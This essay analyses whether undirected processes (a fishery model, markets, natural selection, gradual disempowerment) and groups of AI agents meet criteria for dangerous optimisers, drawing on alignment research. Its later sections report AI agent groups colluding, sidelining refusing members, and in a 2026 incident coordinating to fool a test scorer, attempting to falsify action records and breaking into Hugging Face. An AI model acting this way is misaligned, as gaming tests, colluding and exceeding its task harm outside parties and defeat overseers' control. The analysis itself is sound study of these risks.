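A firm has directors and a state has a government, so there is somebody to persuade, fine or arrest. Many collective processes have nobody directing them. A fishery that anyone with a boat can join is a convenient example because simple arithmetic describes it completely.

### A fishery that anyone can join

Let x be the amount of fish in a bay and E the number of boats. The stock of fish changes at the rate

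dx/dt = 0.5x(1 − x/100) − 0.01Ex

The first term is natural growth, which slows as the stock approaches 100 and food runs short. The second is the catch. Each boat catches fish at a rate of 1% of the stock a year. A unit of fish sells for 10, so a boat earns 10 × 0.01x = 0.1x a year, and it costs 2 a year to run. People add boats while a boat earns more than it costs, and withdraw them when it earns less.

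A boat breaks even when 0.1x = 2, so when the stock is 20 units. At that level the stock grows by 0.5 × 20 × 0.8 = 8 units a year and each boat catches 0.2, so 40 boats catch exactly the growth. The fishery settles at 20 units of fish and 40 boats.

If a disease kills half the fish, each boat earns 1 but still costs 2. Some owners leave, the stock recovers and boats return. If a regulator bans ten owners, the other 30 boats catch only 6 units a year, so the stock starts to grow. Fishing becomes profitable, and newcomers replace the banned owners. The fishery therefore meets Flint's definition of an optimising system, and its basin of attraction includes any starting point with some fish.

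Nobody aims at a fish stock of 20. Together the boats earn 80 a year and cost 80 to run, so they make no profit. A single owner of the bay would run only 20 boats. The stock would settle at 60, the catch would be worth 120, and the owner would keep 80 after costs.

The fishery is also easy to retarget. If a tax raises the cost of a boat from 2 to 3, the stock settles at 30 with 35 boats. Better equipment lowers the stock. If new nets double what each boat catches from a given stock, boats break even at a stock of 10, and the yearly catch falls from 8 to 4.5. Each owner gains by being among the first to buy the nets, but once everyone has them there are fewer fish and still no profit.

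The fishery meets none of the six criteria for a dangerous optimiser as they are worded. It has no broad competence. The owners plan, but nothing plans for the fishery as a whole, and it has no aim that could conflict with human survival. It accumulates nothing, and a government can close it. Resistance to correction is the least clear case, because banning owners achieves nothing if others can replace them, which resembles fighting back. But the newcomers would also have arrived if the ten boats had sunk in a storm, so they aren't reacting to the ban, and the tax works at once.

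### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argued that a process that nobody directs could cause human extinction. His example of such a process is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people lead at different times, so it is also "agent-agnostic", meaning it doesn't much matter who does what. Someone who wants to stop one friend from going to the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend to leave the group. The walkers all want to reach the restaurant, but no boat owner wants a stock of 20, so a robust agent-agnostic process can exist with or without a shared aim.

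Critch's main story is the "Production Web". Companies start selling software that can do most of a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another, until together they can operate without anyone outside the web. Each roughly maximises production in its own industry. People receive many cheap goods, so it is hard to make a legal case that the firms do harm, and even their boards can't tell whether the firms still serve people. By the time everyone is sure that they don't, people depend on the firms too much to shut them down. The firms gradually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

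He then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate themselves instead of losing their business to digital currencies, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract the automated firms, and the others have to follow or fall behind.

Critch explains this with a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course. In the fishery, profits draw boats in and losses drive them out. In the Production Web, competition removes slower firms. A company that keeps its human managers loses customers, and if a government closes one automated company, its rivals take over the work. Correcting a single participant may therefore change very little. Critch recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against harming people, but also reducing the competitive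 pressure and finding ways for firms to cooperate more. He advises against calling the process an agent because he thinks the confusion would outweigh any benefit.

The stories are weaker evidence than the fishery equations. The stock of 20 follows from stated assumptions, but the versions of the Production Web agree because the same person wrote their endings. The stories illustrate what robustness would mean, but they don't show that competition between real firms is strong enough to produce it. One reader objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers might turn against automated ones. Critch himself cites policy research finding that competition has sometimes raised safety standards.

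### Would firms that served their owners do this?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that firms aligned with their owners would not produce this outcome. Such firms would automate, trade and invest as quickly as any others, but to provide something their shareholders wanted. If food or oxygen ran short, their AI systems would work as hard to secure those as to secure electricity for the factories. An AI chief executive that foresaw disaster would tell the board. He considers the story an example of the ordinary alignment problem, in which AI systems fail to do what their owners want.

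Christiano also thought that investors who spend money on human needs would lose their share of the world's wealth to competitors only very slowly. Suppose the average investor saves 99% of their income, and another saves 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that the second investor's share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the loss is smaller, at about 31%.

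Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. If each decision preserves 99.99% of what the owners care about, 10,000 decisions preserve about 37% of it and a million preserve practically nothing. This assumes that the losses multiply and that nobody corrects them. Critch explained why they might go uncorrected. At first, a board meets its AI chief executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them, even though the AI warns that its decisions will then suit the board less well. Every board wants the others to stop doing this, but none can get them to agree.

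Christiano called this a plain case of misalignment, since the system keeps the board happy from day to day while moving away from what the board really wants. Part of the disagreement is about what "misalignment" means. The rest may depend on how much work it would take to check the system. If a small team could do it in a few days, the main failure is that the boards can't agree to pay for the checks, but if it took a large share of the effort that went into training the system, the main failure is technical.

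Critch also suggested that the production sectors of two rival countries might cooperate with each other better than the countries do, and end up overwhelming both countries. Christiano asked why they would, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese one would lose money, and competition would select against it.

Carl Shulman thought governments would step in, because the leading powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and truthful AI advisers would warn their leaders of the danger. He also thought these powers were few enough for a bargain to be feasible. He accepted that America and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but thought they probably wouldn't. Critch was less optimistic. He estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would give up control of their technology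 step by step until people died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system.

Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange for a newsletter on AI alignment, thought the story would no longer seem very plausible if people eliminated either misalignment or failed coordination, or made either much less severe. He guessed that technical researchers could do slightly more good by working on alignment, but thought this mattered less than which problem interested them.

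Aligned AI would not by itself prevent overfishing. If every boat had an AI captain that did exactly what its owner wanted, the stock would still settle at 20, because each owner wants to fish as long as the boat covers its costs. The captains could point out that 20 boats would make 80 a year in total while 40 make nothing, so the owners would have good reason to agree on a limit. But with 20 boats the stock would be 60, and each boat would earn 6 and cost 2, so outsiders would want to join. The limit would hold only if someone could keep them out. Shulman argues that a few powerful governments could do this for AI. The fishery also does its participants limited harm, because an owner who is losing money can leave, whereas people could not leave the Production Web.

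### Selection without foresight

Natural selection is another undirected optimiser. It occurs wherever things vary, pass on their features to copies, and leave more or fewer copies because of those features. A variant spreads when it does better than its present rivals, regardless of where the competition leads. Trees in a forest grow tall because short ones end up in the shade. If all the trees were half as tall, they would get about the same light and need much less wood, but a single taller tree would then do better than its neighbours.

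Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection could apply to AI systems because companies will make many versions, copy the successful ones and drop the rest. He thinks that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species, so the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" for any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense, whatever the system's motives. One of its examples is a system that helps people develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder to understand, though everybody involved may be trying to help.

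A small advantage can be enough to make a trait common. Suppose 1% of the AI agents in use act without asking permission, and businesses find them slightly more convenient, so the ratio of these agents to cautious ones grows by 5% each month. They would make up half of all agents after about eight years, even if no buyer wanted less caution for its own sake.

One objection is that people do the selecting. Dogs and wheat are among the most successful species on Earth because people found them useful, and dog breeders have often selected for obedience. If customers avoid AI agents that exceed their instructions, or the law forbids such agents, selection will favour restraint. A possible reply is that customers can select only for what they notice, so they may end up with systems that merely appear obedient. Dog breeders also don't have to fear that a rival with less obedient dogs will put them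 out of business. Still, evolution does not by itself favour any particular trait, so the forecast depends on what buyers, developers and governments reward.

Natural selection has no plans and no model of the world, so it fails the criteria that require them. Yet it produced human beings, who plan very well and have driven many other species to extinction. An undirected process can therefore be dangerous because of the agents it produces, even if it would never count as a dangerous agent itself.

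### Are markets already superintelligent?

*We shouldn't fear superintelligence because it already exists*, an essay from 2024, argues that being superintelligent, self-improving, hard to align and hard to understand is not enough to make something an existential risk, because markets are all four and people have survived them for centuries. The essay measures intelligence by the ability to produce goods and services, and markets produce more than the same people would without any organisation. It counts the exponential growth of world output as self-improvement. Monopolies and pollution show that markets are hard to align with what people want, and markets are hard to understand because nobody knows everyone who contributed to making even a pencil.

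A critic replied that markets are only mildly intelligent, and gave the example of 15 cats in neighbouring houses who can trade objects and treats through chutes. Together the cats have about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, which is about as many as one person has. They still couldn't learn abstract mathematics, because an exchange of treats carries far less information than the connections inside a brain. A single AI system might have the same kind of advantage over a market of people. Someone else answered that a market can be intelligent in its results even if an observer learns little from any single trade. That is a fair point about pencils, but it doesn't help with problems that somebody has to understand as a whole.

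The essay's argument depends heavily on its choice of measure. If producing more than unorganised people is enough for superintelligence, then a well-run village qualifies, and the first of the four properties is much weaker than the one that worries AI researchers. The essay's narrower conclusion, that markets meet loosely worded criteria, is sound, but the claim in its title is much stronger. The evidence from centuries of survival comes from markets in which people did the work and the buying, and this could change.

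What a market optimises depends partly on who has money. Suppose a company will pay £5,000 a year for a field to put computers on, and the villagers nearby can pay only £3,000 for the food it grows. Unless someone intervenes, the company gets the field. The outcome would change if the villagers became rich enough to outbid it. Markets have served ordinary people fairly well partly because firms needed to pay them wages.

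### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, asks what would happen if large institutions no longer needed people. Wages have made up about 60% of American national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so people do most of the producing and buy most of what is produced. Kulveit and colleagues say that people keep large institutions serving them both deliberately, such as by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and as a side effect of being needed. The side effect is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

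On this account, AI gradually removes the need for people. Firms that insist on human decisions lose to firms that don't. Young people see less reason to train for jobs that machines may soon do, and employers see less reason to train them. As wages fall, people have less to spend, so producers turn to other customers. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but have little say in what the economy does. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food, although total output is enormous.

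The same thing could happen to governments that no longer needed taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue can already be less responsive to their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might resemble them. This comparison supports part of the argument, but the pattern has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one while earning a great deal from it.

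On culture, they argue that ideas have so far needed people to hold and spread them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could also write, spread and act on ideas, a creed hostile to people could persist despite the harm it did to them.

Each loss would make the others harder to repair. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could use their profits to influence elections and public opinion. All this could happen even if every AI system did what its immediate user asked. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome existential because they expect it to be global and permanent, and they write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

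### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing gradual disempowerment scenarios either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few people in charge. If nobody earns wages, income goes to the human owners of capital, whose AI systems could invest for them as skilfully as any rival. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and truthful advisers to warn them if they were losing it. The essay rates scenarios in which all people lose power despite well-aligned AI as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misalignment.

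Kulveit replied that someone can legally own something without having real power over it. Britain's tax office collects money in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Kulveit doubted that a few dozen people really control large states and companies, since leaders often serve the institution more than they direct it. If a government's AI systems served the institution, its leaders might approve decisions they had not made. If they served the president personally instead, the country would have moved towards dictatorship.

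A critic pointed out that English kings were forced to give up power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and later drove out James II, which gave later monarchs good reason to give way. If AI systems took power like that, the result would resemble the traditional takeover story. The example still shows that an office can survive after losing its power, but it is poor evidence that the power can be lost without anybody noticing or fighting.

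*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the best case for the opposite view. It imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several parts of the world, and hundreds more adapting their systems for particular customers. AI systems that flatter people and play down long-term risks sell better than truthful ones. People come to believe that it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on pointless projects, because this belief justifies what they are already doing. The few who object start fewer AI companies and own a shrinking share of the economy. No system needs to seek power in this scenario, although the systems are not fully aligned.

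A gradual change may be easier to stop, because people could watch its early stages and respond with better information and better AI tools than they have today. Jedlička (2026) also objects, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it. He expects resistance, conflict and different outcomes in different countries, which would make a smooth global decline unlikely. Workers have resisted new technology before: English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and more recently Hollywood's writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI.

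He is probably right that the process would meet opposition, but that doesn't show the opposition would succeed, and he accepts that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the cause, people would have to resist before they lost that leverage.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a sequence by which delegation to AI becomes irreversible. It begins with public outrage over selected issues. Democratic debate comes to look inefficient, so governments delegate more decisions to AI. Officials and citizens then lose the skills they would need to challenge those decisions, and eventually they can't take them back. The paper treats policy myopia, or short-sightedness, as the main cause of gradual disempowerment, which is a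 strong claim about institutions that do not yet exist.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which people are disempowered only if they permanently lose any realistic way of regaining influence. Depending on AI, or losing control for a limited time, is not enough. A town that couldn't run its water supply without AI would not be disempowered if it could still change the system's goals or replace it.

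*Who's in Charge?* (2026) is about how people use language models now. Deferring to AI may be sensible, and the paper treats it as harmful when it distorts users' view of reality or leads to value judgements that are not really their own. If teams of people and AI systems produced work that reflected such distorted values, but did it faster and more cheaply than people alone, competition could spread those values through the economy. Researchers can measure harm to individual users today, although such harm falls far short of everyone permanently losing control.

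### The same danger or a different one?

The table applies the six criteria to natural selection, to today's market economy, and to the economy that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

| Criterion | Natural selection | Market economy today | Economy that no longer needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad competence beyond people's | Partly. It produces organisms nobody could design, but slowly. | Yes in production, no in problems that need one mind. | Yes |
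| Planning with a model of the world | No | Firms plan, but nobody plans for the whole. | Firms and AI systems plan, but nobody plans for the whole. |
| An aim in conflict with human survival | No aim | No aim, and firms need workers and customers. | No aim, but human survival no longer helps it to grow. |
| Pursuit of resources and self-preservation | Its products do this. | Firms do this. | Firms and AI systems do this. |
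| Resistance to correction | Not deliberate, though pests evolve resistance to poisons. | Firms lobby, but taxes and laws work. | Yes, through the firms and the people who depend on them. |
| No rival able to stop it | No. People can alter the conditions. | No. Governments can restrain it. | Yes, if every government depends on it. |

The last column meets some of the criteria only because it assumes the outcome, and it fails the criterion about aims in every version. An undirected process may tend towards a state in which people do not survive, even if it has no goal that conflicts with their survival. Criteria that require a goal will exclude such a process, however much harm it does.

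*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate type of risk, which it classes as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single system causing a decisive event. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a classification by Bales in which AI systems could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making it harder for them to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key part in determining humanity's future. Domination suggests an agent that gives orders, but a process with nobody in charge could still incapacitate or disenfranchise people.

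A single agent could also cause a slow and peaceful loss of human control. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that one AI system whose goals include human welfare could find it rational to remove people's ability to overrule it, even without any competition. People might be comfortable and keep their formal authority but be unable to change anything important. A loss of this kind is therefore not enough to show that an undirected process caused it.

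The cause matters because the remedies differ. Engineers might stop a single misaligned system by switching it off or changing its goals. To stop an undirected process, people would need to change the conditions that produce the outcome, as the tax on boats does. There is no hidden plan to uncover, and nobody adapts to the tax in order to keep the stock at 20.

However, the people and firms inside the process can plan. When the tax starts, the stock is still 20, so each of the 40 boats earns 2 and costs 3. Together the owners lose 40 a year until some leave and the fish recover, and those who stay will only break even, so they have a strong reason to hire a lobbyist to oppose the tax.

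## Do groups of AI systems meet the criteria?

If AI systems replaced a company's staff, the company could lose the delays and refusals that now restrain it. Groups of AI systems may also escape other human limits. It takes about twenty years to raise and train an engineer, and engineers can share what they know only by talking or writing. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run a thousand copies as soon as it has enough computers, and the copies can read one another's notes in seconds.

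Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues add in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that copies of one model may have fewer conflicting aims than human colleagues, and that a coordinator could deal directly with every member. If a human manager can supervise ten people, a firm with 1,000 workers needs 100 managers, ten senior managers and a director, so an order from the director passes through two other people before it reaches a worker. An AI coordinator might send a different order directly to each of 1,000 members.

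Copying also has a drawback. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input, and may reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. Five copies that always miss the same faults catch no more than one copy would, just as 20 identical employees would either all refuse an instruction or all follow it.

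AI systems don't necessarily have human scruples, but developers train many of them to refuse harmful requests. Those refusals might restrain a group of AI systems in the way that human conscience can restrain a firm, if they still have an effect when the systems work together.

### General ability without a general agent

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not be an agent. Tomašev and colleagues summarise his model, "Comprehensive AI Services", as one in which superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services with limited tasks than from one system that does everything. A company that wanted a new drug might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules and another to plan the trials, and each would stop when it finished its task. Drexler treated developing new services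 as another service, so AI technology could improve quickly without any program that aimed to improve itself.

A collection of services like this could be more competent than people without having a lasting aim, seeking resources or resisting correction. That is reassuring only if nobody connects the services into a system that plans, as the user does with the language model in Veedrac's paperclip story.

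Tomašev and colleagues give a similar description but draw a more worrying conclusion from it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task that people routinely perform, and suggest that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents with different skills and tools. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The first agent uses a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, then combines the results.

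Cost is one reason to expect such networks. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often buy cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. The agents might form something like a firm, with common goals, or trade services in a market.

A network of AI systems might become generally capable without anyone noticing. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but a network could grow gradually, or improve suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing up the work. It could also hire people for jobs that require physical work or rare expertise.

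The financial report is a favourable example because the work is easy to divide. Some problems are hard to split up, which is why Arbital's imaginary company could play Go no better than its best employee. Whether the hypothesis holds therefore depends on how many important tasks a group of AI agents can divide among themselves.

### When do groups outperform one agent?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of group, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent groups, members worked separately and a final step joined their answers. Centralised groups had a coordinator that handed out work and checked it. Members of decentralised groups discussed the task with one another, and hybrid groups had a coordinator but also allowed some direct discussion. Every arrangement had the same tools and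 total computing budget.

The table gives the performance of the worst and best kinds of group on each type of task, relative to a single agent.

| Task | Worst kind of group | Best kind of group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 57% better | 81% better |
| Web research | 35% worse | 9% better |
| Common business activities | 11% worse | 6% better |
| Command-line computer tasks | 19% worse | 2% better |
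| Fixing faults in real software | 15% worse | 2% worse |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 70% worse | 39% worse |

In financial analysis, several agents could look into regulations, news and company accounts at the same time. The average score rose from 0.349 for single agents to 0.631 for centralised groups. In *Minecraft*, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, putting the materials in place and crafting it. A centralised group divided the task among three members, assigning one to the recipe, one to the list of materials and one to the crafting, although only the crafting was needed. The group used much of its budget on messages.

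Groups tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. Better models might therefore reduce the advantage of working in groups. But people tend to give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again succeed less than half the time.

The equal budgets make the comparison fair but probably understate what groups can do in practice. A developer with a hundred times as much computing power may be able to make good use of it all with a hundred agents but not with one. The newest models in the experiment also date from 2025.

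Later experiments give conflicting results on how performance changes as groups grow. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that performance rises with the number of agents up to a point and then falls. On logical reasoning, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy dropped by 27.45% when the number of agents rose from one to eight. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadrupled the amount of text they had to process.

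In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), by contrast, performance kept improving up to 128 agents. The agents left messages in a shared store and read only a limited amount of it, and nobody assigned them separate parts of the task. Adding one broken agent to seven working ones left the score at 19.4%. The group could also keep working when each agent was absent from four steps out of five, because its findings stayed in the store. So how large a group can get before it becomes too large depends partly on its design. The same design could make a harmful group hard to stop, since removing any one member would have very little effect.

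### Do groups behave as safely as their members?

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that a group of AI agents can drift towards harmful behaviour even if each member would pass a safety test on its own. They call this "agentic alignment drift". Their main concern is collusion, in which agents cooperate at people's expense.

Suppose two companies let AI systems decide how much of a product to make. The product costs nothing to make, and its price is 12 minus the total output. If each system does the best it can given the other's output, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each company earns 16. If each makes only 3, the price rises to 6 and each company earns 18. Either could earn more in a single round by making extra, but over many rounds both may learn that if one limits its output, the other will too. They could settle on 3 units each without communicating,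 and customers would pay 50% more per unit.

Someone who tested one of these systems alone would see nothing wrong with making 3 units. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi et al., 2026) describes experiments in which language-model agents in markets of this type learned to divide the market between them without being told to collude. It also cites groups of agents that developed a shared bias even when the individual agents did not show it.

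Each of the two sellers does what its owner asked, but at the customers' expense, so whether they are "aligned" depends on whose wishes count. The example is therefore good evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss a harm, but weaker evidence that agents that cared about everyone affected would drift into causing harm.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group of agents behaves as well as one agent running the same model. They set up an AI consultancy whose managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a software team that divided up its programming. The consultancy received ten business problems based on cases where American regulators had taken action against companies. In one, it had to increase a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done by discriminating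 against some borrowers. One of the software team's tasks was to recommend news articles that would get many views, when false stories attracted more. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

With Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, groups did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the ethics of the consultancy's proposals from 1 to 7, using principles taken from Anthropic's published guidelines, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher on average. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing the work, which earned a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues left out the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human graders who did not know which proposals came from groups also found a gap.

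Agents given a narrow part of the problem tended to lose sight of the ethical limits on the whole. Refusals were also less effective, because the other agents stopped emailing those that refused and carried on without them. Suppose six agents each independently refuse a harmful project half the time. A project that needs all six will go ahead only 1 time in 64, but one that any two of them can finish will go ahead 57 times in 64. A conscientious agent can therefore protect the public only if the others need it or if it can stop them.

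The tasks deliberately set profit against ethics, and Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model shows the gap. But the problem may be hard to fix with more of the usual checks. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports that having agents review one another's work, or giving them a group chat, did not reliably make a team behave like a single agent. It suggests that agents need to know the whole system's safety goals and have the authority to act on them.

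### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

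OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Each had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data. By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into in the intended way, an oversight by the test's designers. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave messages for others in a software store they all used.

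On the evening of 8 July, one agent asked on a message board for ideas about its impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Around 1,200 agents eventually used the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents started with separate aims but soon shared one, because each was trying to get a passing score and a general method of fooling the automatic scorer would help them all. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI was not running.

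About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent assigned work to other agents, which often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the new agent. But it sent only about 10% of the assignments made while it was active, and other agents became the main organisers of the attack on Hugging Face.

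The agents also developed rules for working together. They named "owners" for shared files and used words such as "hold" and "veto" to stop one another from interfering. Once, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent looked for a precedent, announced a countdown, heard no objection and replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked that agent. These rules did not always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead.

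Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, often among agents whose budgets had nearly run out. One volunteer tried to delay by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise because the results could help hundreds of others, and the volunteer appears to have decided to go ahead.

The attack grew out of this research. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details on the internet and posted them. After another breakthrough the next morning, hundreds of agents switched to the attack, and about 700 eventually took part. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One agent decided not to take part.

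The investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives. By this classification, 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 were trying to help other agents or the group. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

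Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They found that the model made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, so it may have made the group look better coordinated than the group was. The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had received some training in collaboration, which might explain why they treated requests from strangers as instructions.

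### One agent, a group agent or an undirected process?

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single internal OpenAI model, acting in hundreds of places. "One agent" is still a poor description of them, because the copies had different tasks, budgets and memories. They disagreed, overwrote one another's work and sometimes had to be persuaded. However, the number of agents does not always affect what a system can do. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) finds that one agent with a library of skills can perform about as well as some groups and costs less to run.

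The group comes closer to meeting List's conditions for a group agent. The message board contained a shared description of the situation, most members worked towards a common goal, and they acted on what they read there. Their false belief about the scorer is also consistent with group agency, because agents often act sensibly on mistaken beliefs.

The causal test of group agency would need an experiment, which nobody ran. Someone could have told the agents that the scorer did not check their methods. A single agent that wanted a passing score would then have submitted the hidden data and stopped. Treating the group as one agent would have predicted its behaviour well if the whole group had done the same, but not if hundreds of agents had continued to explore Hugging Face out of curiosity.

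Some of what happened looks more like an undirected process. Nobody set out on 8 July to attack Hugging Face, and the leading agents changed as the work went on. After OpenAI erased a message board on 6 July, new agents created another two days later, apparently without knowing about the old one. This resembles the fishery, where new boats replace banned ones. But nobody in the fishery wants the overfishing, whereas the agents knew they were breaking into Hugging Face and meant to do it.

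Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity then fell sharply, but so many other agents had also stopped that one can't tell whether the group depended on its coordinators. The investigators do not know why the agents stopped.

Groups of AI systems are probably best described as loosely organised group agents with no permanent leader. The table compares such agents with the six criteria for a dangerous optimiser.

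| Criterion | Did the group meet it? |
|---|---|
| Broad competence beyond people's | Not shown. It was skilled at hacking, and achieved things its members probably could not have done alone. |
| Planning with a model of the world | Yes. Agents divided up long projects and predicted the results of each step. |
| An aim in conflict with human survival | No. The agents wanted to pass a test. |
| Pursuit of resources and self-preservation | Yes for computers and login details. Some members gave up their own chances for the group. |
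| Resistance to correction | Partly. Agents tried to falsify records of their actions, but to fool the scorer more than people. |
| No rival able to stop it | No. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July. |

The group had a harmless aim and still carried out a serious attack to achieve it, much as Omohundro predicted for his chess robot. The incident is good evidence that AI agents can form a common plan and seek resources without being told to, but it is weak evidence about takeover, because the group never found the general method of cheating it sought and its members had no goals that required power over people.

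### What the law counts

Laws on advanced AI often apply their criteria to one model at a time. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later adjustments.

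Suppose a company connects twelve specialised models, each trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Together, their training took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the European threshold, but neither law counts the total. Even a thousand copies of one model would count the same as a single copy, because copying requires no further training.

Some legal rules would still apply to such a group. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using evidence such as its abilities and number of users, although the classification would apply to the model and not the group as a whole. The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, meaning products that use models. A group sold as one product for screening job applicants, for example, would have to meet the rules for that use. It is much less clear who would be responsible for a network that formed when agents from fifty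 companies began trading services.

The case for counting training operations is reasonable. Developers can measure them before releasing a model, and Kim and colleagues found that performance rose with the ability of the underlying model in every arrangement they tested. Twelve weak models may well be less dangerous than one strong one. But no per-model threshold, however low, would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the agents did together what OpenAI had expected to test them on separately.

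Most of AI companies' own thresholds for self-improvement already measure what a whole laboratory can produce, rather than a single model. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators or operators of networks could watch for groups that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information. They would need records of which agents communicate with one another, and in a network spanning fifty companies, each company might hold only its own records.
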